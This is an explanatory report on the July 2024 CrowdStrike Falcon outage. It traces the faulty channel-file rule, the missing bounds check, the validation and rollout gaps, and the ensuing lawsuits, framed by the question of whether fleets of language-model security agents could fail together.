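# The July 2024 CrowdStrike Falcon outage and what it implies for fleets of language-model security agents

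## What is CrowdStrike Falcon, and what happened on 19 July 2024?

CrowdStrike Falcon is a security product from the American company CrowdStrike that companies, hospitals and governments install on their computers to detect and stop intruders. One part runs on servers in the cloud, and the other runs as a program on each protected machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent those machines a small file of new detection rules. The file had a defect that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it, about 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, a large bank could not process card payments, and hospitals called off appointments.

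### What the software does

Falcon is endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. An endpoint is a device on a network, such as a laptop, phone or server. The White House budget office gave US federal agencies instructions for adopting EDR in *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), which defines EDR as continuous, real-time collection of data from endpoints, combined with rule-based automated response and analysis.

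Older antivirus programs mostly compare files with a list of known malicious ones, which an attacker can evade by slightly altering each copy of a file. EDR software also records what programs do. If a word processor starts a command shell that contacts an unfamiliar server and begins reading stored passwords, someone has probably opened a malicious document, even if the file isn't on any list. When activity matches a rule describing this kind of behaviour, the software can alert an analyst, block the action, or cut the machine off from the rest of the network.

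Falcon runs on a customer's machine, the host, through a component that CrowdStrike calls the sensor. Sensors report what they record to CrowdStrike's cloud. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president of the company, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that this traffic comes to trillions of events a day (Meyers 2024, *Testimony of Adam Meyers*). He compared the result to community immunity in public health, since stopping an attack at one customer helps protect all the others. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a system that can send a sound rule to every customer within minutes can spread a faulty one just as fast.

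CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways that new detection material reaches the sensor. Sensor Content consists of program code and machine-learning models, and comes only with a new version of the sensor, which customers install when they choose. Rapid Response Content is configuration data that CrowdStrike sends from the cloud between versions. Its rules fill in the fields of a detection capability already in the sensor. It arrives in numbered files called channel files, which the sensor stores on the host's disk.

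The rapid route exists because attackers change their methods faster than a software company can write, test and ship a new version. Meyers also said that intruders are taking less time to move from the first machine they enter to others on the same network. A rule held for the next sensor release might well arrive after the attack it describes. Meyers said CrowdStrike therefore sends 10 to 12 content updates on an ordinary day, which comes to about 4,000 a year. The update that caused the outage was one of these routine releases.

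Ordinary Windows programs run in user mode, where each has a private region of memory, so if one crashes, the other programs and Windows itself keep running. The core of Windows and many drivers run in kernel mode, the most trusted level of the system, where they share a single region of memory. If a driver crashes there, the entire operating system crashes with it, as Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains. Falcon's sensor includes a driver that runs in kernel mode, so a fault in it can stop the whole computer.

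### The 78 minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, which was 06:09 in Johannesburg and 00:09 in New York. It was still Thursday evening at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, which is presumably why Microsoft's first account dates the release to 18 July.

The file was channel file 291, which holds Falcon's rules about named pipes, a means for Windows programs to pass data to one another. Attackers also use named pipes in command-and-control toolkits, which let them control machines they have already broken into. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), published the next day, the new rules targeted malicious pipes that the company had recently observed in common toolkits of this kind. The company's 24 July review described the purpose more modestly, as gathering data on possible new techniques.

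When a sensor loaded the new rules, its driver tried to read memory out of bounds, and Windows crashed with a blue error screen. CrowdStrike withdrew the defective content at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected hosts that had not yet fetched the file, but it could not by itself restore those that had crashed, which customers' staff at first had to repair by hand.

### Who was exposed

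A host was at risk only if it met all of these conditions:

- it ran Windows;
- it had version 7.11 or a later version of the sensor;
- it was online at some time between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC;
- it received the file during that time.

CrowdStrike called such hosts "susceptible to a system crash", which leaves open whether all of them crashed. The version number matters because 7.11, which the company made generally available on 28 February, introduced the capability that the faulty rule relied on. Mac and Linux machines with Falcon installed kept running because they do not use channel file 291. Windows hosts that did not connect during the window, such as a laptop switched off until 05:30 UTC, were also unaffected.

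None of these conditions depended on who owned the machine or what it was for. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024) reproduces exchanges on this point from September. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the subcommittee, asked why the outage had affected federal agencies as well as commercial firms, naming the Social Security Administration and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other agencies defend their networks. Meyers replied that the file went to Windows sensors generally and would have affected any system that was online at the time with the relevant version of Falcon. He had said earlier that CrowdStrike distributed the updates to all customers "in one session".

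### How many machines

The figure of 8.5 million affected Windows devices comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), posted on 20 July. Microsoft wrote that it "currently" estimated that number, and that it was less than one per cent of all Windows machines. It did not explain how it reached the estimate.

Microsoft's later technical post, *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, helps narrow down how the company arrived at its estimate of 8.5 million affected devices. Windows can send Microsoft a report after a crash, and the company's engineers identified reports from this outage by the distinctive trace the fault left in them. According to the post, those reports came from only a subset of the devices in the earlier estimate, because Microsoft samples crash reports and collects them only from customers who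 have agreed to send them. Microsoft must therefore have scaled up from a sample or used some other record of which machines had gone offline, but it has not said which. CrowdStrike's preliminary review gives no count of its own.

The estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. The "less than one per cent" figure also calls for caution, because Microsoft opened the same post by noting that this was not a Microsoft incident, and a small percentage suited that message.

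### Why so small a share did so much harm

The percentage is small because the total includes every Windows machine, even home computers. Falcon's customers are mostly organisations, many of them large. According to Meyers, they included 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states as of April 2024. Microsoft explained the damage the same way, saying that the enterprises that use CrowdStrike run many critical services.

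Delta Air Lines is the best-known case. In a securities filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), Delta told investors that the outage had led to about 7,000 flight cancellations over five days. As a rough comparison, Fortune (2024) reported that Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations, while affected airlines had trouble with passenger check-in and preflight weight-and-balance calculations. An airline's own computing arrangements also affected how badly it fared. Delta said that more than half of its IT systems ran on Windows, and its staff had to resynchronise applications after restarting them.

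In South Africa, the outage hit Capitec, the country's largest retail bank, with some 22 million customers. Capitec attributed the disruption to CrowdStrike, and the news site TechCentral reported that it affected online banking, the mobile app and card payments. The bank restored its cards, cash machines and app the same day.

The hospital group Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, lost access to patient records and scheduling. It cancelled all non-urgent visits at its hospitals and clinics for that Friday, one of its hospitals told patients (Cooley Dickinson, 2024). Its emergency rooms stayed open. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024) described effects on hospitals that ranged from little or nothing to delayed procedures and diverted patients. Some of the harm was indirect, coming through suppliers or because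 a local emergency call centre was down. A count of crashed machines does not include this indirect harm, since a hospital could lose a service without any of its own computers crashing.

### Neither an attack nor a machine's decision

On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike's chief executive wrote in *To Our Customers and Partners* (Kurtz, 2024) that the cause was a defect in a content update and that "this was not a cyberattack". Meyers repeated this to Congress two months later. Microsoft's analysis supports the technical part of the statement. Its engineers examined crash records and found an invalid memory read in CrowdStrike's driver, with channel file 291 present on the crashed system. Crash records cannot show what the people who wrote a file intended, so the evidence that the defect was not deliberate is mainly the company's word. But everything that happened can be explained without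 an attack, and none of the accounts from Microsoft, the hospitals or the House committee suggests one.

The outage's effects resembled those of an attack closely enough to interest people who plan for one. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, called the outage "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do to us". Mark Green, the House committee's chairman, read her remark out at the hearing.

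Green also asked Meyers whether an AI or a person had decided to launch the update. "AI was not responsible for making any decision in that process," Meyers answered, and he described the release as standard procedure without naming the person who approved it. The question was reasonable because CrowdStrike sells Falcon as an AI-powered product and the sensor contains machine-learning models. Those models are part of Sensor Content, however, and CrowdStrike describes the Rapid Response Content that failed as behavioural heuristics, separate from the AI on the sensor. An automatic program checked the rules before release and passed them, and the sensors loaded the file without human approval, but both followed fixed procedures. People at CrowdStrike decided to send the file, following a routine that had worked for years.

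Delta, Capitec and Mass General Brigham are in different industries, and each had its own staff to look after its machines. All three still lost machines within the same 78 minutes, through no action of their own that day. Organisations can now also hand security work to language-model security agents, programs in which a language model investigates alerts and then proposes or takes a response through software tools. Each organisation may run its agents separately, as it runs its computers, yet rely on the same underlying model as many others. An agent that mistakenly ordered a healthy server to be disconnected would also stop the work that depends on it, even if nothing crashed. Why did separately run machines fail together in July 2024, and could separately run language-model agents do the same?

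## How did a configuration file crash Windows?

Channel file 291 contained a rule that required Falcon's driver to examine a 21st piece of information about activity on the computer, but the driver's list held only 20. The driver read the value just past the end of the list, treated it as an address, and tried to read from that address. No memory existed there, so Windows stopped the whole computer.

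Most of what outsiders know about the components involved comes from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published on 6 August 2024. Microsoft's separate analysis of crash records confirms part of it.

### From a rule to a comparison

CrowdStrike's programmers begin with a Template Type, a detection capability they compile into the sensor. It works like a blank form with a fixed number of fields, each for one kind of information. The Template Type behind the outage arrived with sensor version 7.11 and covers interprocess communication, which includes named pipes and the other ways running programs exchange data.

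The Template Type Definitions file lists how many inputs each Template Type uses, what kind of data each input needs, and which channel file carries the rules. Engineers write rules on screens based on this file. The Content Validator, the cloud program that checks rules before release, also relies on it.

A Template Instance is a single rule, made by filling in the fields of a template. The fields contain regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For example, `update.*` matches any text that begins with "update". CrowdStrike bundles several Template Instances into a channel file and sends it to the sensors.

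On the host, the Content Interpreter, part of the sensor's C++ code, compares these patterns with activity on the machine. When a program creates a named pipe, for example, Windows notifies CrowdStrike's driver, csagent.sys, which has registered for such events. The sensor combines the notification with other information about the system to prepare a list of input values, and the interpreter tests those values against the patterns in the rules. A hypothetical rule might look for a pipe whose name begins with certain letters and whose creator is a word processor.

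The channel file supplies patterns, and the sensor supplies the values to compare with them. CrowdStrike stresses that a channel file contains no program code, even though its name ends in .sys, like a Windows driver's. That is accurate, but the patterns determine which values the driver looks up, so a change in the data can still trigger a bug already in the driver's code.

### Twenty values for 21 fields

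The definitions file specified 21 input fields for the interprocess-communication Template Type, but the sensor code that called the Content Interpreter supplied only 20 values. Insinuator (2024), a security blog, inferred from CrowdStrike's description that someone had apparently written the number 20 directly into the source code. A number written there would not change when an engineer edited the definitions file.

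The sensor expected 21 inputs and received 20, as Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD* correctly reported. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), released the same day as the full analysis, said instead that the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive repeated this account, so many readers learned the wrong numbers.

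Channel file 291 had the 21 fields that the definitions file called for, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values. The summary is barely defensible if "provided" means that the new rules had 21 fields filled in. But it wrongly suggests that the update, which doesn't supply values, supplied one too many. If the file had contained a surplus field, it would have been malformed and the fix would have been to shorten it. CrowdStrike's lasting repair was instead to make the sensor code supply 21 values.

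### Why the earlier rules did no harm

The sensor had contained this mismatch since version 7.11 came out in February, nearly five months before the outage. CrowdStrike released its first rule for the new Template Type on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April, none of which caused a crash.

All four had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any text, so the interpreter doesn't need to read the corresponding value. The missing 21st value made no difference as long as no rule depended on it. CrowdStrike's tests had also used wildcards in that field, which is one reason they missed the mismatch.

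On 19 July, the company released two more rules in a new version of channel file 291. One rule had a specific pattern in the 21st field. To check whether this pattern matched, the interpreter had to fetch a value that the sensor had never prepared.

The machine crashed only when the sensor evaluated the file's new rules, which CrowdStrike says happened the next time Windows notified the sensor of interprocess communication. Ordinary programs routinely use named pipes to communicate, so most machines probably crashed soon after loading the file.

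### The read that stopped Windows

When Windows crashes, it can save a crash dump, a record of what the processor was doing and of some of the computer's memory. CrowdStrike published an annotated dump from one affected machine. It shows the driver fetching an input for the interpreter, and in simplified form the instructions do this:

```
get_input(inputs, index):
    record = inputs[index]
    if record == 0:
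        return nothing
    size = read memory at record
    text = read memory at record + 8
    return text, size
```

Here `inputs` is an array, a row of equally sized slots in memory. Each slot contains a pointer, the address of a small record with the size and location of one piece of text. Indexes start at zero, so 20 slots have the indexes 0 to 19.

| Slot | Index | Index in hexadecimal | Contents in CrowdStrike's dump |
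|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 00 | valid pointer |
| 20th | 19 | 13 | valid pointer |
| 21st, past the end | 20 | 14 | `ffffd6030000006a`, not a valid address |

The faulty rule led the driver to ask for index 20, and the crash followed in four steps:

1. Each slot is 8 bytes wide, so the driver went to the position 160 bytes after the start of the array. This is the first byte beyond its end.
2. It loaded the 8 bytes there as though they were a pointer.
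3. It checked whether the pointer was zero, the usual mark of a missing value. The number was not zero, so it passed.
4. It tried to read the size of the text from that address. Windows had no memory assigned to the address and stopped the computer.

Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read because the program reads past the memory set aside for the array. The first such read, in step 2, did no damage by itself because the neighbouring memory was readable. Windows crashed only when the driver used the value it had read as an address.

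Judging from the published numbers, the driver seems to have loaded the bad address from the opening bytes of the first text record. The first pointer in the array leads to the memory immediately after the array, so that record began exactly where a 21st pointer would have been. The lower half of the value, hexadecimal 6a or 106, is a plausible size for a piece of text. The upper half matches the beginning of other kernel addresses in the same dump and may be left over from earlier use. If this reading is right, the driver would have found the same kind of unusable value almost every time, rather than random data that might have been harmless on many machines, which fits how consistently the machines failed.

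Microsoft's crash dump supports the same conclusion. The invalid address is different, but its lower half is again a small number, hexadecimal 74 (decimal 116). The driver failed at the same instruction, after the same check for zero, with hexadecimal 14 (decimal 20) as the index. However, Microsoft's engineers had only a compressed record of the machine's state, and their post did not address how the channel file led to the fault. The evidence that the array had 20 valid entries therefore comes from CrowdStrike's dump, although Microsoft's independent record of a request for index 20 makes it more credible.

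*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes the fault as an iteration over 21 entries of a 20-entry array, which suggests a loop that ran one step too far. The published instructions instead show a single lookup at a position that the channel file specified. A loop that fetched all 21 entries every time would also have failed with the earlier rules, whether or not they used a wildcard.

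Some crashed machines had a channel file that consisted entirely of zeros. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* explains these files, which might look like a more obvious cause of the crash, as a result of it. When a program creates a file, Windows first fills the space on the disk with zeros so that nobody can recover old data from it. Windows may keep the real contents in memory and write them to the disk a little later. The sensor could therefore read a complete channel file from memory and crash the computer before Windows had saved the contents, leaving only zeros on the disk after a restart.

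### Why error handling did not help

CrowdStrike had designed the Content Interpreter to cope with faulty rules or, in the words of its preliminary review, to "gracefully handle exceptions from potentially problematic content". An exception signals that an operation has failed. In Windows code written in C or C++, a programmer can put a risky operation in a `try` block and recovery instructions in an `except` block. If the operation raises an exception, the program runs the recovery instructions and continues.

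This method does not work for every bad address. OSR, which runs seminars on Windows debugging, explains the difference. If a driver reads from an invalid address in memory that belongs to ordinary programs, Windows raises an exception that the driver can catch. Drivers need this protection because a careless or malicious program may pass them a bad address. If the invalid address is in the kernel's own memory, Windows must treat the error as a sign that something is seriously wrong with its most trusted code, so it stops the machine without giving the driver a chance to recover.

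The address on 19 July was a kernel address. The Windows debugger's summary in CrowdStrike's dump gives the stop code 0x50 with the warning "This cannot be protected by try-except," which Microsoft's *Bug Check 0x50* repeats for programmers. According to Microsoft, Windows then shuts down in a controlled manner to prevent further damage. A driver that is accessing the wrong memory might otherwise corrupt files or other programs' data.

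Microsoft's guidance also mentions a probe, a function that tests an address before a driver uses it. OSR calls this advice a half-truth. The standard probes only test whether an address lies in the part of memory that belongs to ordinary programs, so they reject every kernel address, even a valid one. A probe would have been useless for CrowdStrike's array because its 20 good pointers also led to kernel memory, so the driver had to avoid making the bad read.

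### The check that was missing

A bounds check compares an index with the length of the array before the program uses it. In the simplified code above, it takes two extra lines and a count of the inputs:

```
get_input(inputs, count, index):
    if index >= count:
        return nothing
    record = inputs[index]
    ...
```

With 20 inputs, a request for index 20 would have ended at the first line, so the driver would not have loaded the bad pointer and Windows would have kept running. The rule would still not have worked, because the 21st value did not exist, and an attack that only this rule could detect might have gone unnoticed. For customers, a missed attack would have been far less harmful than losing the machine.

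On 25 July, six days after the outage, CrowdStrike added the bounds check to the function that retrieves input strings. It also added a check that the number of inputs matches the number the rules expect. It planned to release both by 9 August in an update for all Windows sensor versions from 7.11 onwards. The same update raised the number of supplied values from 20 to 21. Until customers installed it, the Content Validator would accept only a wildcard in the 21st field, so older sensors would never have to fetch the missing value.

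CrowdStrike also patched the tool that compiles Sensor Content so that it checks whether each Template Type provides the right number of inputs. This catches a mismatch before the sensor reaches any customer. Engineers wrote the patch on the day of the outage, and the company put it into use on 27 July. CrowdStrike reported that the check found no other Template Type with the wrong number of inputs on any platform.

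The missing check was an ordinary mistake. Out-of-bounds reads ranked sixth in the research organisation MITRE's 2024 list of common software weaknesses, which Bernardi and colleagues cite. In C and C++, programmers mostly have to check array limits themselves, and they sometimes forget. Newer languages such as Rust check array indexes automatically in ordinary code. *Asterinas* (2025), a paper about an operating system written in Rust, uses the CrowdStrike outage to argue for memory-safe languages in the kernel. It also acknowledges that such a system must include some "unsafe" code, because the compiler cannot verify every low-level operation. Even when an automatic check catches a bad index, programmers must decide how the kernel responds, and if it halts, the customer's computer still stops working.

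### Could an attacker have used the bug?

A memory error that crashes a computer can sometimes let an attacker take control of it. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 claimed that the Falcon bug could be exploited this way, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Dismisses Claims of Exploitability in Falcon Sensor Bug*. Qihoo said the conditions existed for privilege escalation, in which an intruder with limited access gains greater powers, or for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs a program on someone else's machine.

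Qihoo traced the crash to memory corruption while the driver was checking instructions. It described the driver's rule processor as a virtual machine, a small computer simulated in software, and called it Turing-complete, meaning it could in principle carry out any computation. An attacker might then use carefully chosen rules to gain control of kernel memory. Qihoo compared this with Duqu, malware that had exploited Windows' font-processing code.

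CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (7 August 2024) rejects the claim that attackers could exploit the bug. According to the company, the bug reads memory but gives an attacker no way to write to it. Even an attacker who fully controlled the value in the 21st slot would gain nothing, the company says, because the driver only compares that value, as text, with a pattern. CrowdStrike's engineers followed the code after the faulty read and found no path to further memory corruption or to control of the program. They also disputed the comparison with a virtual machine, writing that the interpreter runs a fixed sequence of matching operations and cannot change its own instructions, allocate memory or do general arithmetic.

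An attacker would also have to get a suitable rule onto the machine. The sensor accepts channel files only over a connection it has verified as CrowdStrike's. It checks each file against a cryptographic fingerprint after downloading it and again before loading it from disk. Changing a stored file requires administrator rights, and the attempt should trigger an alert.

CrowdStrike has the stronger case on the published evidence. Both crash dumps show a failed read, and in the passages SecurityWeek quoted, Qihoo asserts that an attack is possible but doesn't demonstrate one. But a crash dump records only what happened on one machine with one rule, so it cannot rule out every other use of the bug. Ruling those out depends on CrowdStrike's examination of its own code and on the work of two outside security firms, which the company did not name in its reply. CrowdStrike and Qihoo both sell security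 software, so both had a commercial interest in the dispute.

Safeguards like those around the channel files can also contain bugs. CrowdStrike's *CVE 2025-1146* describes an error that the company later found in how its Linux sensor verified connections to the cloud. Someone who controlled the network traffic might have been able to intercept the connection between the sensor and CrowdStrike. The error did not affect the Windows sensor, so it does not support Qihoo's specific claim.

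## Why did testing and validation pass the faulty file?

A test could expose the error only if it ran the sensor's real code, which supplied 20 values, on a rule with a specific pattern in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's tests that ran the sensor used a wildcard in that field, and the program that checked the faulty rule did not run the sensor.

### What each check examined

CrowdStrike could first have caught the error when it compiled the sensor, turning its source code into a working program. The definitions file listed 21 fields and the code supplied 20 values, but the company's build tools did not compare the two numbers.

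CrowdStrike then tested the new Template Type both manually and automatically. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, these tests checked whether the right data passed through the Template Type and produced the right alerts. The automated part was a fixed set of 12 test cases covering all supported versions of Windows. An employee chose the contents of the test channel file by hand, and every rule in it had a wildcard in the 21st field. The tests therefore missed a possible crash and also didn't show whether the 21st field worked at all. Testing that required a rule that matched one value in the field and rejected another, and apparently nobody wrote one.

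CrowdStrike's employees and some early adopters also run each new sensor version before its general release. For version 7.11, this trial ended on 28 February, a week before the first production rule for the new Template Type came out. CrowdStrike runs Microsoft's certification tests for Windows drivers with the channel files current at the time, so those tests could not cover a rule written months later either.

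On 5 March, the company stress-tested the Template Type on various operating systems and workloads, measuring the load on the computer, the effect on performance and the number of detections. The test used a rule designed to match any possible value. Such a rule produces many detections, which makes it a severe test of performance, but like the wildcards in the test cases, it could not reveal the missing value.

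The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April also had a wildcard for the 21st value, so running them on millions of customers' machines showed only that the sensor worked when it did not need that value.

The last check was the Content Validator, which compares a channel file with the definitions file. On 19 July it passed a rule that used 21 fields because the definition also had 21. The validator was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, but the sensor did not. CrowdStrike's preliminary review attributed the failure to "a bug in the Content Validator" and "problematic content data", which is slightly misleading because the rule matched its definition.

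| Check | Did it run the sensor's code? | Did it use a specific pattern in field 21? |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | no | no rule involved |
| 12 automated test cases | yes | no |
| Stress test, 5 March | yes | no |
| Four releases, March and April | yes | no |
| Content Validator, 19 July | no | yes |

### Why several checks gave so little assurance

Everyone involved assumed that the definitions file described the sensor correctly. The validator depended on this most directly, because comparing a rule with its definition cannot reveal that the definition itself doesn't match the sensor.

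Five imperfect checks can together catch almost every defect if they fail for unrelated reasons, because a defect has to get past all of them. Suppose each check misses one defect in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that a defect passes all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a share *c* of all defects is invisible to every check because the checks rest on the same assumption. If each of *n* checks independently misses a share *p* of the other defects, the chance that a defect gets through is:

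```
c + (1 - c) × p^n
```

If *c* is 2 per cent, *p* is 10 per cent and there are five checks, the result is just over 2 per cent, about 2,000 times the first figure. A sixth check built on the same assumption would hardly lower it. These numbers are invented, since CrowdStrike has not published how often its checks miss defects, but they illustrate why the number of checks matters less than whether at least one would still work if the shared assumption were false.

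CrowdStrike's long record of successful routine updates was a fair reason to trust the process with ordinary rules, but it was weak evidence that the process would handle the first rule to use an untried field.

### The trial run that CrowdStrike left out

CrowdStrike did not run the two new rules in a real Content Interpreter before sending them to customers. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike said it released them based on the tests in March, the success of the earlier rules, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator".

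CrowdStrike tested each Template Type once, with one rule, when it was new. Later rules needed only the validator's approval. But a new rule can make old code do something for the first time, as the faulty one did. The procedure would make sense if rules were harmless data and all the risk lay in the code that reads them.

CrowdStrike could have tested the new channel file by loading it on a Windows computer with sensor version 7.11 and letting a program open a named pipe. The computer would almost certainly have crashed, given how consistently customers' machines failed. Urgency is a good reason to release rules without waiting for the next sensor version, but a much weaker reason to skip a test that might take minutes. CrowdStrike does not claim in either of its reports that this rule was too urgent for such a test.

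### Delta's negligence claim

Delta Air Lines made this omission central to the lawsuit it filed against CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. The airline claims that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of having "cut corners" and bypassed the testing it advertised, for its own profit, as ABC News reported in *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*.

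CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss Delta's lawsuit, and on 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe granted part of the request. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that she allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, though she did not decide whether it was. A claim of computer trespass also survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that she dismissed the claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission.

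Michael Carlinsky, a lawyer for CrowdStrike, replied that the remaining claims would be "contractually capped in the single-digit-millions of dollars" or fail on their merits. Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike has also countersued, pointing out that other airlines recovered faster. These points do not rebut the claim that a test on a single computer would have caught the fault, which the technical evidence supports. But proving that claim is not enough to establish gross negligence, which is a much more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake. CrowdStrike could cite its test cases, stress test and validator as evidence that it took care.

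The case has not reached trial. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reported in January 2026 that it had no trial date. CrowdStrike told investors in its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, was still under way. The courts were still considering who was to blame in June, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

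Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike for negligence. A federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025 because the US Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal on 20 May with a one-word ruling, "Affirmed". In September, one passenger asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). The dispute is about which claims the Act overrides, so it is unlikely to settle anything about testing.

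### The shareholders' allegations

CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued, alleging that the company had misled investors about its testing and that they lost money when the share price fell by nearly a third after the outage. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller who oversees the state's public pension fund, led the suit. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the shareholders, citing former employees, alleged that CrowdStrike had "no test plans and no quality assurance team" and put "speed over everything else". They also alleged that it had released other faulty updates in April and May 2024.

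Judge Robert Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the shareholders' suit, *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation*, on 12 January 2026. He considered 15 statements by the company and found that 13 could not support the claim, in several cases because the shareholders had taken them out of context. When CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said "We test more than anyone else", he was describing outside tests of how well Falcon stops intruders. The company had mentioned a "quality assurance team" in a passage about making its products usable for people with impaired vision, and Pitman called the shareholders' reading of that passage "borderline sanctionable".

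The other two statements said that CrowdStrike met federal security requirements for cloud services. The shareholders argued that those requirements call for a quality assurance team separate from the programmers. CrowdStrike replied that the rule only separates certain duties and mentions testing as an example. Pitman found both readings plausible and declined to choose between them at that stage. He accepted that the two statements might have misled investors, but held that the shareholders had not made a strong enough case that anyone at CrowdStrike meant to deceive investors or was severely reckless. He wrote that the former employees' warnings were too vague and that nothing specific showed that Kurtz or the company's president knew of the earlier faulty updates.

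The dismissal does not show that CrowdStrike's testing was adequate, because at this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to fraud. Pitman also thought that, because CrowdStrike had advertised its Rapid Response Content as automatic and immediate, investors would more plausibly have understood that it did *not* go through the tests ordinary software does.

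The shareholders chose not to amend their complaint, and the court entered final judgment on 28 January. They did not appeal in time, so the judgment stands, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report filed in March 2026.

### Repairs to the testing

Besides the fixes to the sensor itself, CrowdStrike announced these changes to its checks:

- **27 July 2024:** the build tools began checking each Template Type's number of inputs.
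- **By 6 August:** automated tests used a specific pattern in every field of every existing Template Type. CrowdStrike also made such tests compulsory for new ones.
- **By 6 August:** new procedures required a test of every new rule before release, even if the Template Type had already passed with an earlier rule.
- **By 6 August:** engineers had finished fuzz testing the Template Type behind the outage, which means feeding it large amounts of random or malformed input. They were extending this to other parts of the sensor that handle Rapid Response Content.
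- **By 19 August (planned):** the Content Validator would reject any rule that used more fields than the sensor supplies.

The comparison in the build tools and the test of every new rule are the most valuable changes, because neither relies on the definitions file being right. The validator's new check works only if it uses the correct number of inputs, and CrowdStrike's analysis does not explain how the validator obtains that number. The number can also differ between sensor versions, and customers do not all update at the same time, so the check has to allow for the oldest sensor that will receive the rule. CrowdStrike also added a staged rollout for rules.

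### What rests on CrowdStrike's word

Microsoft's crash records confirm how the driver failed but do not cover what happened before release. CrowdStrike is the only source for the 12 test cases, the wildcard in each of them, the stress test and the validator's mistaken expectation. Its account is credible in one respect, because a company trying to look careful would hardly invent a validator that could not detect the problem. It omits who approved the rules and whether anyone had proposed testing them on a real sensor. The former employees' claims do not fill those gaps, since no court has tested them.

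Outside reviewers could have checked CrowdStrike's account, but the company does not appear to have published their reviews. In August 2024, it said that it had hired two independent software security firms to examine the sensor's code, and that a separate independent review would cover its quality process from development to release. Both firms had already started work, beginning with the code and process behind the outage. CrowdStrike published its own root cause analysis, as it had promised, but it never promised to publish these reviews. Delta's lawyers may obtain internal test records through discovery, though the public will see them only if they enter the open court file.

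## Why was the file sent out without a staged rollout?

CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor in stages, but it sent Rapid Response Content to every connected sensor at once. It regarded the rules in this content as data and wanted them to reach customers quickly. In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small group of machines, called the canary, and checks for problems before releasing it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had sent channel file 291 to a few thousand hosts and watched them for ten or twenty minutes, nearly all of the 8.5 million machines that crashed would probably have kept running.

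### The two release paths

A new sensor version went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to customers in general. Customers could use Sensor Update Policies to choose, for each part of their fleet, whether to install the latest version (N), the one before it (N-1) or the one before that (N-2). A hospital could put N on a few office computers and N-2 on the machines in its operating theatres, so that faults in a new version would be found elsewhere before it reached the theatres.

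Rapid Response Content went through none of this. As Adam Meyers told Congress, CrowdStrike distributed it to all customers in one session, so an N-2 policy gave the theatre machines no protection on 19 July. The company's preliminary review suggests this less directly. In it, CrowdStrike writes that customers have "complete control over the deployment of the sensor", but makes no such claim for Rapid Response Content and promises more control over it in future.

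| | Sensor releases | Rapid Response Content before the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Form | program code and machine-learning models | configuration data |
| First recipients | CrowdStrike's staff, then early adopters | all connected sensors together |
| Customer's choice | N, N-1 or N-2 for each part of the fleet | apparently none over timing |
| Frequency | with each new version | 10 to 12 updates a day |

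An older sensor protected a host only if it predated version 7.11. That version was nearly five months old at the time of the outage, so a host could be two versions behind and still crash.

The gradual rollout of version 7.11 did not catch the defect either, because no rule yet needed the 21st value. The rule that later triggered the defect went out everywhere at once. A staged rollout can reveal only faults that appear while somebody is watching the early machines, so it could have caught this one only when the rule was released.

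### Were the rules only data?

CrowdStrike's reports do not explain why it released the rules this way. Most findings in its root cause analysis describe something that went wrong, but Finding 6 is only a recommendation: "Each Template Instance should be deployed in a staged rollout". CrowdStrike's general description of Rapid Response Content points to two likely reasons. The content is configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver", and it lets the company respond to new threats "at operational speed".

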